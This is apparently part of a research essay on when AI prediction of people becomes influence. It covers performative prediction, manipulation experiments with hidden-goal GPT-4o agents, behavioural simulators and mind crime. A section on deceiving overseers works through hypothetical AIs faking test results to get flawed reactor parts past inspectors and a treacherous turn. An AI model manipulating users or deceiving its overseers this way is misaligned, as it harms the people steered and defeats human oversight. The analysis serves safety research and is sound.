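Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested AI agents that pursued a hidden goal. Each of their 233 participants worked through three imaginary situations, which concerned either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that needed an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

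All the agents ran on GPT-4o. The neutral agent tried to help. The manipulative agent had instructions to steer the participant towards one of the harmful options without revealing this. Its prompt set a reward of 100 points for success, 50 if the participant chose another harmful option and none for the good one. The strategy-enhanced agent had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and inducing guilt.

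In the emotional situations, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative agent, 41.5% with the strategy-enhanced one and 12.8% with the neutral one. For purchases, the rates were 61.4%, 59.6% and 28.3% in the detailed results, though the paper's abstract gives 62.3% for the manipulative agent and 35.8% for the neutral one. The hidden goal made a large difference to how often people switched in these imaginary choices, but the list of tactics made no significant difference.

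As Sabour and colleagues describe it, the experiment can't show whether theory-of-mind reasoning itself made the agents more persuasive. They write that both manipulative agents used a theory-of-mind framework to reason about the user's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions before replying. If so, no agent had the hidden goal without that reasoning, and comparing either manipulative agent with the neutral one measures only the combined effect of the goal and the reasoning.

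Of the prompts printed in the paper, only the strategy-enhanced agent's includes an instruction to take the user's perspective and understand their beliefs, emotions and preferences. The manipulative agent's prompt contains the goal and the points. The two manipulative agents were about equally effective, so if they ran on these prompts, that is weak evidence that the instruction adds little. The evidence is weak because the strategy-enhanced agent was also given the tactics, and clumsy tactics might have cancelled out a benefit from taking the user's perspective. Its tactics may have been clumsy, since 28.9% of participants discussing purchases with it reported signs that it was trying to influence them, compared with 13.2% for the manipulative agent, although this difference was not significant.

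The experiment can't measure the effect of personalisation either. All three agents, including the neutral one, received a description of the participant's personality and an instruction to tailor their advice to it.

To isolate the effect of reasoning about beliefs, a study would need at least two agents with the same hidden goal, tactics and personal information, and would have to instruct only one of them to reason about what the user believes and wants. Even then, the other agent might do it, because omitting the instruction does not remove what GPT-4o learned in training. A cleaner experiment would find the model's internal states that carry information about the user's beliefs, disable them, and measure how much less persuasive the model becomes.

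## When does accurate prediction of people become influence over them?

A persuasion trial measures how much a persuader changes people, whereas a test of predictive accuracy only compares forecasts with what people did. A system can predict people perfectly without influencing them, and it can have a good deal of influence even if its predictions are no better than a coin toss. A developer might still hope to support a capacity claim with accuracy tests, which cost less because they can use old records of behaviour.

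### Seeing a report and attaching one

Suppose an AI designs reactor parts and has the records of past inspections. Inspectors approved 90% of the designs that came with a long safety report and 50% of those that came without one. The AI can use these records to forecast which designs will pass, but they don't show that attaching a long report would help a design pass.

For example, half of the designs may have been simple and half complex. Inspectors may have approved 95% of the simple ones and 45% of the complex ones, whether or not there was a report. If engineers wrote long reports for 90% of the simple designs and only 10% of the complex ones, the approval rates would be:

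With a report: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

Without a report: 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 45% = 50%

Inspectors would approve 70% of the designs whether the AI now attached a report to every one or to none.

The forecast from the records is P(behaviour | circumstances), the chance that people will behave in some way given what the forecaster observes. An interventional prediction, written P(behaviour | circumstances, do(action)), is a forecast of what people will do if the system acts in a given way. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means that the system causes the action rather than just observing it. In the example, P(approval | report) is 90%, but P(approval | do(report)) is 70%.

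This notation makes it possible to put a number on influence. A system's influence over a target behaviour is the largest change in the chance of that behaviour that any action available to the system produces:

Influence = max over a of | P(b | c, do(a)) − P(b | c, do(nothing)) |

Here b is the target behaviour, c is the circumstances, and a ranges over the available actions. If attaching a report is the AI's only action, its influence over the inspectors is zero.

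Ordinary records rarely show what effect an action had, because whoever took the action usually had a reason for it. An experimenter can measure the effect by assigning the action at random. In the trust game run by Dezfouli and colleagues, the predictor was trained on data from people whose trustee repaid them at random, so the adversary could use it to work out how different repayments would affect people's behavior.

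### Two groups and one message

Suppose everyone in a group receives an offer. Half the people always accept and half always refuse. Everyone who accepts wears a green badge, and no one else does. A program that looks at the badges can predict every answer correctly, but it has no influence over the answers because no message would change them.

In group B, each person has a 50% chance of accepting, and nothing about them shows whether they will. If the program sends no message, its predictions are right half the time. But if it sends a certain message, everyone's chance of accepting rises to 70%, so the program's influence is 20 percentage points.

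A limit on accuracy would prohibit the harmless program in group A and allow the one in group B. A limit on the accuracy of interventional predictions would also prohibit the program in group A, because the badges show what people will do after any message or none. That program is harmless because none of its available actions has an effect.

Interventional prediction matters when a system has many actions to choose from. Suppose the program in group B can send any of 1,000 messages, and only one works, raising the acceptance rate by 20 points. If the program picks a message at random, it raises the rate by 0.02 points on average. If it can predict the effect of each message, it raises the rate by the full 20 points. The influence defined above is 20 points in both cases because it describes the best available action. Interventional prediction determines how much of that influence the program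 can use.

A capacity claim therefore has to limit both interventional prediction and the available actions, and limiting accuracy alone does neither. Preventing a system from sending the effective message protects people even if the system can predict that message's effect. If the system can send the message but can't predict what it will do, people are protected only while the system has to guess, and the program that tested headlines on a news site's readers shows how quickly experiments can replace guessing.

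An AI can also influence people with very little forecasting if its actions are effective. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the use of AI to design social and economic rules. It cites a study that put people into a network where each could cooperate with their neighbours or not. An AI with a fixed policy recommended that people break off contact with uncooperative partners, and cooperation rose. The AI could influence who dealt with whom, which has a powerful effect in a game of this kind.

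### When the forecast is the action

In the examples so far, the program makes a forecast and then acts, but often the forecast is itself the action. If a navigation app reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. If a video site predicts that someone will like a clip and puts it at the top of the page, that person is more likely to watch it.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible, since any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the answer that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954. Write ŷ for a published forecast and y for the outcome, both between 0 and 1, and let R be the function that gives the outcome each forecast would cause:

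y = R(ŷ)

A forecast ŷ comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ), where R(ŷ) is the outcome when people are told ŷ. Suppose the forecast is the share of drivers who will take a certain bridge, and R(ŷ) = 0.8 − 0.5ŷ. If the forecast is zero, 80% of drivers take the bridge, and higher forecasts deter some of them. A forecast of 0.8 / 1.5, or about 53%, will come true. At least one such forecast exists as long as R has no sudden jumps. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1.

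More than one forecast of the same event may come true if published. Suppose savers withdraw their money from a bank if they expect others to. A forecast that 5% will withdraw might come true, and so might a forecast that 90% will. The forecaster would be right either way, but the choice of forecast would change withdrawals by 85 percentage points. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions affect people, and shows that such predictions are often undesirable. A perfect record may be a result of influence, which is a further reason not to rely on accuracy.

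Perdomo and several colleagues had brought the idea to machine learning in 2020, under the name performative prediction. Ordinary machine learning assumes that a model has no effect on the data it predicts. In performative prediction, putting a model into use is an action that changes people, or an intervention in the causal sense, as *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes it. Write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce once that model is in use. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average error on data D. The error that matters after release is the performative risk:

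PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

If φ is the model now in use, the performative risk of a new model θ splits into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the brackets is the new model's error on people as they are now. A developer reduces it by learning, which means finding a model that better fits the existing data. The term in brackets is the change in error caused by changing the people, and reducing this term is called steering.

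For example, suppose a video recommender's predictions of what viewers will watch are wrong 20% of the time. A new version would be wrong 18% of the time if viewers' tastes stayed the same. But its recommendations make their tastes more alike, so it is wrong only 10% of the time. Learning has reduced the error by 2 percentage points, and steering viewers has reduced it by another 8. Someone who sees only the fall from 20% to 10% will conclude that the recommender has become much better at predicting people, even though most of the fall came from changing their tastes.

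Regular retraining on fresh data doesn't expose the problem. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that people produce while it is in use. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if

ε < γ / β

where ε measures how far the data shift when the model's settings change, γ how sharply the error curves upward around the best settings, and β how strongly a change in the data alters the direction in which training pushes the settings. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by εβ/γ or less, so if that ratio is 0.5, five rounds leave at most about 3% of the original distance. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never count against it. A developer who kept checking the model against people's latest behaviour would find nothing to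 correct, however much the model had changed them.

### Performative power

Economists have trouble measuring the power of digital platforms, partly because it is hard to say what market a platform is in. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, suggest measuring directly how much a firm can change the people who use its system:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

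The sum runs over every person u in U. The symbols mean:

- U is the set of people, and |U| is the number of people in it.
- F is the set of actions the firm can take, such as switching to a different predictor, and f is one of them.
- z(u) is the data about person u as things stand, such as how long they spend watching a certain kind of video.
- z_f(u) is what those data would be if the firm took action f.
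- dist is a measure of the distance between the two, which the investigator chooses.
- E is the average over whatever is left to chance.
- sup is the supremum, which is the largest value if there is one, and otherwise the value that the actions can approach but not exceed.

Performative power is therefore the average change in people under the action that would change them most. Let z(u) be person u's chance of accepting the offer and dist be the absolute difference. Performative power is then 0 in group A and 0.2 in group B, the same as the influence calculated above.

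The two measures differ when an action moves people in opposite directions. Suppose a message raises the chance of accepting by 20 percentage points for half the people and lowers it by 20 for the rest. The overall acceptance rate doesn't change, so the program has no influence over it, but its performative power is still 0.2. A developer worried about how a system affects particular inspectors should measure the change in each of them, because opposite changes can cancel out in an average.

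High influence is easier to establish than low influence because performative power is a supremum over possible actions, so the measured effect of any one action is a lower bound. Hardt and colleagues derive lower bounds for platforms from existing studies of how an item's position on a page affects what people choose. An upper bound is much harder to get, because an experimenter who tries ten messages without success hasn't ruled out an effect from an eleventh that works differently.

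Hardt and colleagues also find that, in a simple theoretical market, performative power is highest for a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to individuals. Competition and outside options reduce it, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes can end up with none. For an AI that designs reactor parts, the equivalent of an outside option might be a second laboratory where inspectors could get the same measurements. This would reduce the AI's influence without changing anything inside it.

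They also prove a limit on how much more a firm can gain by steering people than by learning from existing data. The less performative power the firm has, the lower this limit is. The result formally supports Carroll and colleagues' suggestion that systems with little power over people will have little incentive to change them.

### How well Centaur predicts people

How well current systems predict people depends on whether they forecast an individual's next choice, an individual's behaviour over a whole task, or the average effect of an action on a group.

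One of the broadest attempts to forecast individual choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. The extra training increased the number of the model's adjustable values by only 0.15% and took about five days on a single processor.

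Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants for testing. For each choice, Centaur received the instructions and everything the person had done so far, and assigned a probability to each option. The score was the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the option the person chose, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64% for the person's choice. The original Llama scored 0.58 (about 56%), and a set of specialised psychological models scored 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

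Centaur also did better than Llama on tasks that differed from those in its training. One was a familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another offered three options in a task that Centaur had seen with two. The researchers had also deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training. On a test of it, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 19% and 15%.

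These results come from predicting one choice at a time, with the person's real history available at every step. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested whether Centaur could also produce human-like behaviour by itself. They illustrate the difference with a task in which one of two options pays off more often until the odds swap halfway through. Suppose someone chooses the first option 55 times, notices the change, and then chooses the second 45 times. Predicting that each choice will repeat the previous one is right for 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a program that used this rule to generate its own choices would never switch options.

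Centaur had a somewhat similar fault in this task. It predicted single choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less clearly to the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. The choices it had to predict came from a standard learning model, not people. In another task, which used human data, people explored more when they had more turns left, and Centaur did not reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had run Centaur alone on the same task and found that it earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two teams compared different statistics, so both results may be right. But a simulator that matches people's average score could still be wrong about when they change their minds.

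This weakness limits how useful Centaur would be for planning influence over many steps. An adversary trained against a simulated person who never notices a change would rely on people not noticing. It would probably do worse against real people, no matter how well the simulator predicted single choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, found another weakness. In four tasks, they replaced the instructions in Centaur's input with a command to choose the letter J every time. A person given that command would presumably press J, but Centaur kept predicting the choices of people who had received the original instructions, and it predicted them better than the specialised models in all four tasks. It did the same when the researchers removed the instructions. Its predictions were significantly worse than with the original instructions, so it made some use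 of them, but much of its accuracy came from patterns in the choices themselves. Those patterns can't show how people would respond to an instruction that nobody has given them, which an interventional prediction would require.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur is a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition", because it proposes no mental mechanisms. They argue that it could fit almost any data with some statistical regularity, even data in which memories grew stronger over time, which no serious theory of human memory would allow. If they are right, Centaur is a behavioural predictor on a very large scale. It may still contain mentalistic representations. Nobody designed any into it, but Llama, the model it was built on, may have formed some while learning from a vast amount of human writing.

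### Crowds and individuals

Language models now forecast the average effect of an action on a group fairly well. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before their experiments and asked how large each effect would be. The models could not search the web, and the results became public only after the models' training data ended. These are interventional predictions, because each one predicts what people will do if an experimenter acts in a given way.

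The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much people differ on the outcome. For a yes-or-no question that half of people answer yes, this is about 2.7 percentage points. Predicting the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082, or about 4.1 points. Vivalt also calculated the average squared error, which counts large misses more heavily. It was 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.030 for the older GPT-5.1 on the same papers, and 0.040 for a forecaster who always predicts no effect.

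A system with errors of this size could do much better than chance at finding the one message in a thousand that raises acceptance by 20 points. But human researchers had designed the treatments and described them in detail, and effects that large may be harder to forecast than typical ones.

A model can also simulate people realistically and still misjudge how they would respond to an action. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries, some of whom had received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change. Three small language models answered questions as each person, based on a profile. On a scale from 0 to 100, their answers were wrong by about 24 to 26 points on average, nearly as good as two simple statistical models fitted to the data, which were wrong by 23 to 24 points. But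 the language models misjudged the effects of the messages and exercises by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the statistical models.

Li and Ji looked for the prompt that gave the most accurate individual answers among people who had received no message, which is all a developer could check before running an experiment. That prompt made the estimated effects of messages less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on environmental action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. One reason may be that the models tied actions too closely to beliefs. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 in the answers simulated by GPT-4o-mini. A model with this error will tend to predict that a message that changes beliefs also changes actions.

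These results may differ from Vivalt's because Li and Ji used much smaller and older models, or because Vivalt asked for the effect directly instead of simulating each person. Developers should not assume that current models still have the weakness Li and Ji found.

Individuals are harder to predict than groups. A "digital twin" is a model that tries to answer new questions as a particular person would, based on that person's earlier answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from a survey of 2,058 Americans, who had each answered hundreds of questions, were about 72% accurate. That is 88% of the score people got when their answers were compared with their own earlier ones, which implies that people matched themselves only about 82% of the time.

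Much of this apparent knowledge of individuals can come from knowing what most people say. If nine out of ten people answer yes to a question, a model that always says yes will be 90% accurate without identifying the person who answers no. A better test is whether the model can tell people apart, so *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with their human counterparts across all participants, one question at a time. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins' answers rose and fell from person to person exactly as the real ones did. Simpler personas reached 0.145, and personas with no information about the person reached 0.080. Full digital twins did better, but the paper calls their correlation modest and compares it to the one between height and intelligence.

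Later work has found the same problem. According to *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models that inferred people's personalities from their writing often gave estimates close to the population average, which kept errors low but revealed little about any individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) likewise warns that matching overall survey results doesn't show that a model has reproduced any individual's answers.

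An AI that predicts individuals poorly can still influence a decision made by only a few people. Suppose a panel of five inspectors decides by majority, and each inspector independently has a 50% chance of approving a flawed design. The panel then approves it 50% of the time. If the design comes with an explanation that raises each inspector's chance of approving to 70%, the panel approves it about 84% of the time. To choose that explanation, the AI only needs to predict that it works on inspectors in general. If all five must agree, the same explanation raises the panel's chance of approving from about 3% to 17%, which is a smaller increase in percentage points but makes approval more than five times as likely.

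### A prediction nobody computed

People may also change their behaviour because they believe an AI has predicted it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this in four studies with 1,305 people, using a task based on Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle about prediction and choice.

Participants saw two boxes. Box A held $1, and box B held either $3 or nothing. They could take both boxes or only box B. The researchers told them, falsely, that an AI had already predicted their choice. Box B supposedly held $3 if the AI had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Because the contents were fixed before participants chose, taking both boxes paid $1 more than taking only box B, whatever box B held.

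In the largest study, 45% of people took only box B, giving up a sure dollar, when told that an AI had predicted their choice. The share was 42% among people who had first exchanged a few messages with the AI, and 15% among those told that a random process had filled the box. Across the first two studies, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% interval 2.45 to 4.70). Supposed predictions by human experts also had an effect in a later study, which used imaginary situations such as a job interview. People made the equivalent choice in 37% of cases when a human expert had supposedly predicted it, 27% when an AI had, and 11% when there was no prediction.

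Giving up the dollar can make sense for someone who thinks the prediction is probably right and treats their own choice as evidence of what box B contains. If they put the chance of a correct prediction at q, they expect 3q dollars from taking only box B and 1 + 3(1 − q) dollars from taking both, so taking only box B is better only if q is more than two-thirds. Participants in the AI conditions put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, which is below that threshold, and those who took one box gave similar estimates to those who took both. Some people may have had much higher estimates, but beliefs about accuracy alone don't seem to explain the result. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how much they try to act the way they expect themselves to.

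Under the earlier definition, the available action was telling people that an AI had predicted their choice. In the largest study, this changed the target behaviour by 27 to 30 points. Limiting the system's predictive ability would not have prevented the effect, because the system had no ability to predict. It is uncertain how well the effect carries over to larger stakes, since only a few dollars depended on the choice.

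In the last study, people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had "predicted". It always gave the same answer, one box for some participants and two boxes for others, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but a simpler explanation is that people learned from their payoffs. Nearly all of the rise came from the people for whom the AI always predicted two boxes. Box B was always empty for them, so anyone who took it alone got nothing and had a good reason to take both boxes next time. They were moving back towards what people do when there is no AI. Even so, 31% of them took only box B in the final round, twice the rate in the random condition of the earlier study. Under either explanation, someone who tracked only the AI's accuracy would have seen it improve by more than eight points with no change in the AI.

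### Limits on the effect itself

A developer or a government can also set limits on a system's influence directly, without asking how well it predicts people. They can measure this influence with controlled experiments like those Akbulut and colleagues ran on Gemini 3 Pro.

Some AI developers have included influence in the frameworks they use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models capable of systematically and substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to lead to severe harm. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, also had risk levels for persuasion, but in April 2025 the company dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracks and left the matter to rules on how people may use its products.

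Measuring influence precisely takes a lot of people. If about half would make a certain choice anyway, an experimenter needs roughly 2,100 people in each group to estimate the change to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence. Five inspectors are too few, so a developer would have to test the system on other people and assume that inspectors respond similarly. Even then, the result would be only a lower bound on the system's influence.

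Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. Because of the words "or the effect", a regulator does not have to show that anyone built the system to distort behaviour. The prohibition could apply equally to systems that represent people's beliefs, rely on a small behavioural predictor, or make no predictions at all.

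The article also requires that the technique appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken". Testing the second condition means comparing what people do when the system acts with what they would have done if it had not, so evidence of how accurately the system predicts them can't show whether this condition is met. The decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A company that falsely told its customers that an AI had predicted their choices would be using a deceptive technique, and many of them might choose differently as a result, but the loss of a dollar would hardly count as significant harm.

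## Which risks depend on representing minds, however good the prediction?

A limit on influence covers only harm that a system causes by changing what people believe or do. For most such harm, a small behavioural predictor or a set of counters can be as dangerous as a system that represents minds. The best case that representing minds matters for risk rests on deceptions that a system can't practise without doing so, and on harms that could happen inside a computer without affecting anyone outside it.

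### Deceiving an overseer once

The systems that steered people in experiments had plenty of data to learn from. The predictor that Dezfouli and colleagues built for the task with two squares learned from 484 people, and a program that compares two headlines needs a couple of thousand readers. An AI whose goal requires getting one flawed reactor part past its overseers can't learn through repeated attempts, because the overseers may shut it down after a failure.

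Suppose there are 100 ways to present the part, only one would fool the overseers, and the AI picks one at random each time. If the overseers notice half of its failed attempts and shut it down when they do, its chance of succeeding first is:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 2%

If they notice only 5% of failures, its chance rises to about 17%. An AI that could work out in advance which presentation would fool them would need only one attempt.

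In AI safety, a "treacherous turn" is when a system behaves well while its overseers can still stop it, then turns against them once it can succeed. In a 2021 discussion with Garrabrant, the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah gave an argument for the safety of an AI confined to science and engineering. He said that it would know little about people, and that a successful treacherous turn requires modelling them. He found this mostly convincing for systems somewhat more intelligent than humans, but not for systems of unlimited intelligence.

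Shah's argument supports the structural claim only if "modelling" people means representing their beliefs and goals. Defending that claim requires showing that a behavioural predictor would fail in a new situation. For example, inspectors normally approve a part with good vibration results, and an AI has faked those results. On the morning of the inspection, a colleague emails the inspector to say that the vibration rig has been out of calibration all week. A predictor that has learned only how inspectors respond to good results will still forecast approval. An AI that has access to the email and represents what the inspector believes about the rig can forecast that she will ask for a second measurement, and fake that too, even if nobody has sent such an email before.

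Some researchers treat theory of mind, the ability to represent other minds, as a requirement for deception. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 1983 argument by the psychologist Heinz Wimmer and a colleague that deceiving someone indicates theory of mind, because the deceiver's plan has to include giving the other person a false belief. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists three requirements for strategic deception: theory of mind, pursuing goals, and representing one's own situation, such as whether one is being tested.

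These statements are partly true by definition. If deceiving someone means intending them to have a false belief, a deceiver must represent beliefs. But the danger at the reactor is that an inspector wrongly approves a part, which can happen without any intention to deceive. DeepNash's weak scout drew out the opponent's spy because training had strengthened moves that won games. A defender of the structural claim can fairly answer that DeepNash had trained against copies of itself in a game with fixed rules.

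Experiments on language models don't settle whether deception in a new situation requires representing beliefs. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, Thilo Hagendorff found in 2024 that GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies in test scenarios, while an older GPT-3 model failed even simple ones. It is unclear whether the improvement came from larger models, different training or memorised text. If GPT-4 relied on memorised text, the scenarios were less new to it than they appeared.

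Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested the mechanism more directly, using guessing games and simulated stock trading. The tests covered two families of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Some behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the mechanism proposed to explain it. In other tests, changing what the recipient knew changed how strongly a model preferred to deceive. We would expect this second result if the structural claim were true, because a deceiver who considers what the victim knows can adapt to a new victim. But a model could show the same effect if it had learned only that false statements tend to go with uninformed listeners, without representing knowledge as a cause of what people do.

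Experiments like this are also hard to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that when researchers change a scenario, they may change what a model believes or only get it to play a role. The paper also holds that a system can have a belief without an explicit internal representation of it. If a system can also understand other people's beliefs without explicitly representing them, it could adapt its deception to each new overseer without containing any state that an engineer could identify as "what the overseer knows".

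The main reply to the argument from unrehearsed deception is that broad behavioural data might be enough. The email about the vibration rig is new, but people have often received warnings about faulty thermometers, scales and fuel gauges. A predictor trained on millions of such cases might forecast that the inspector will want a second measurement, even without being given a variable for her beliefs. If accurate prediction tends to produce representations of minds, the predictor may have formed one anyway. Either way, the danger depends on how well it predicts the effects of its actions the first time it tries them.

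A narrow predictor is much less useful for this kind of deception. A reader of *Thoughts on Human Models* gave the example of a police data scientist who trains a simple statistical formula to predict which crimes detectives will solve. The formula contains information about how detectives work, but it seems odd to worry that it is close to planning the perfect crime. A criminal could use it to choose a type of crime detectives rarely solve, but it couldn't help them lie to a particular detective. The formula is limited because it was trained on a narrow set of outcomes, and adding a variable for what detectives believe would not by itself make it dangerous.

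The reply therefore removes most of the independent support that unrehearsed deception seemed to give the structural claim. Examining a system's structure would still have one advantage over measuring its first-attempt accuracy, which developers can do only in the situations they think of testing. If they could establish that the system had no means of working out what an overseer knows, that would also protect them in situations they had not thought of.

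### Simulated persons

The second argument for the structural claim is about the people a system might create while making predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "mind crime" for moral harm that an AI does within its own computations, for example if those computations contain conscious beings who suffer.

Arbital's *Mindcrime* compares predicting a person with modelling an aeroplane. A rough model might include only the plane's shape, mass and engine power, but an engineer needs one that simulates airflow over the wings. As the model's predictions improve, it may come to resemble a detailed simulation of the flight. Similarly, a very accurate model of a man, Fred, might resemble human thought closely enough to be conscious. The model wouldn't have to be Fred, or even human, to matter morally. An AI that considered thousands of hypotheses in which Fred was unhappy might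 then create thousands of unhappy beings, and end each one when new evidence counted against that hypothesis.

Limiting an AI's influence does not address this harm. Suppose an AI runs on a sealed computer and nobody ever reads its output, so it has no influence. If it tests 1,000 designs on 10,000 simulated versions of each of five inspectors, it runs 50 million simulations. If those simulations are conscious, sealing the computer does not protect them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that regulations may have to cover harms "entirely within the private thought of AIs". They would let a digital actor play a character in pain, as human actors do, but not if its "method acting" created an internal character that itself suffered.

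The argument assumes that a computer program can be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman accept this, though they offer all their propositions tentatively. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) cites a survey in which about 55% of philosophers of mind favoured physicalism, the view that the mind is physical, and 28% favoured a non-physicalist view. The survey supports the assumption only loosely, because a physicalist may think consciousness requires a biological brain.

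However, consciousness may not be necessary for moral standing. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI with no feelings could in principle count as a person if it had a sense of justice and a conception of the good, the two capacities in John Rawls's political account of persons. The argument concerns whole AI systems but, if correct, may also apply to a model inside one. All of this is still speculative, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as largely hypothetical.

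An efficient predictor might never need to simulate a whole person. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an inspector is tired, and that tired inspectors notice a certain crack 40% of the time and rested ones 80%. The chance that this inspector notices it is:

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 80% = 68%

This takes one line of arithmetic, whereas the brute-force method would simulate thousands of inspectors and count how many noticed the crack. Yudkowsky raises this possibility himself but doesn't think it settles the matter. A model that handles some parts of a mind abstractly may still compute the rest in enough detail to be conscious.

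Mind crime shows that safety can depend on what happens inside a system, but it does not support the structural claim as defined earlier. Mentalistic representations are not sufficient for mind crime. The toy story program represents Anna's belief about her keys, but nobody would call it a person. Such representations may not be necessary either. Dennett's Martians calculate the movements of particles without using beliefs or desires, but if a computer program can be conscious, a particle-by-particle calculation of a whole human being probably would be.

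A ban on mentalistic representations could even make the problem worse. Predicting people with belief variables takes little compute, and an AI that can't use them but still has to predict people well may turn to a more detailed simulation. Yudkowsky similarly worries that blocking some ways of modelling humans will leave an AI with alternatives that are unusually likely to be conscious.

Limiting predictive accuracy would remove one reason to build detailed models of people, but an inaccurate model could still be a person. A detailed simulation of someone, given the wrong memories, might predict the real person's behavior very badly and still suffer.

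To rule out mind crime, developers would need what Yudkowsky calls a nonperson predicate, a test that returns either "not a person" or "don't know" for any computation. It may return "don't know" for harmless programs, but it must never return "not a person" for a person. It also has to pass programs powerful enough to do the work developers need, since a test that always returned "don't know" would be useless. Arbital gives several reasons to expect that building such a test would be hard. Philosophers disagree deeply about which programs would be conscious. Approving a whole type of calculation may not be safe, because even a simulation of gravity could in principle contain objects arranged into a computer that runs a person. Yudkowsky also thinks developers couldn't safely ask a powerful AI to solve the problem, because predicting what people would conclude about consciousness is unusually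 likely to involve simulating them.

Confining an AI to a technical domain should reduce the risk, but won't necessarily remove it. Someone who reads toaster oven instructions works out what the writer meant, and an AI might do the same with an engineering manual. Yudkowsky also suggests that a conscious subsystem could arise in a part of an AI that has nothing to do with people, such as the part that allocates memory.

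Making a system less like a human mind also carries a moral risk. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* argues that such a system is less likely to have moral standing, but that if it does, people will find it harder to meet their obligations to it.

### Parts that pursue goals

A program that predicts someone pursuing a goal may have to solve the same problem they do. For example, a program that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves has to find strong moves, so it may contain a search for ways to win. Kumar and Garrabrant worry that a program built to predict people's preferences could acquire agent-like subsystems in this way.

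A subsystem that searches for winning chess moves is harmless if its search affects only a forecast of the next move. It becomes dangerous if it chooses outputs to serve a goal of its own. Accuracy tests might not reveal this. When more than one forecast would come true if published, as with the bank withdrawals, such a subsystem could publish the one that served its goal and still have a perfect record.

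Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling people makes such subsystems only slightly more likely. One reason to agree is that the subsystems may arise without any information about people. In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant said he expected powerful systems to contain processes that optimise for something, in code too tangled to separate into clear levels.

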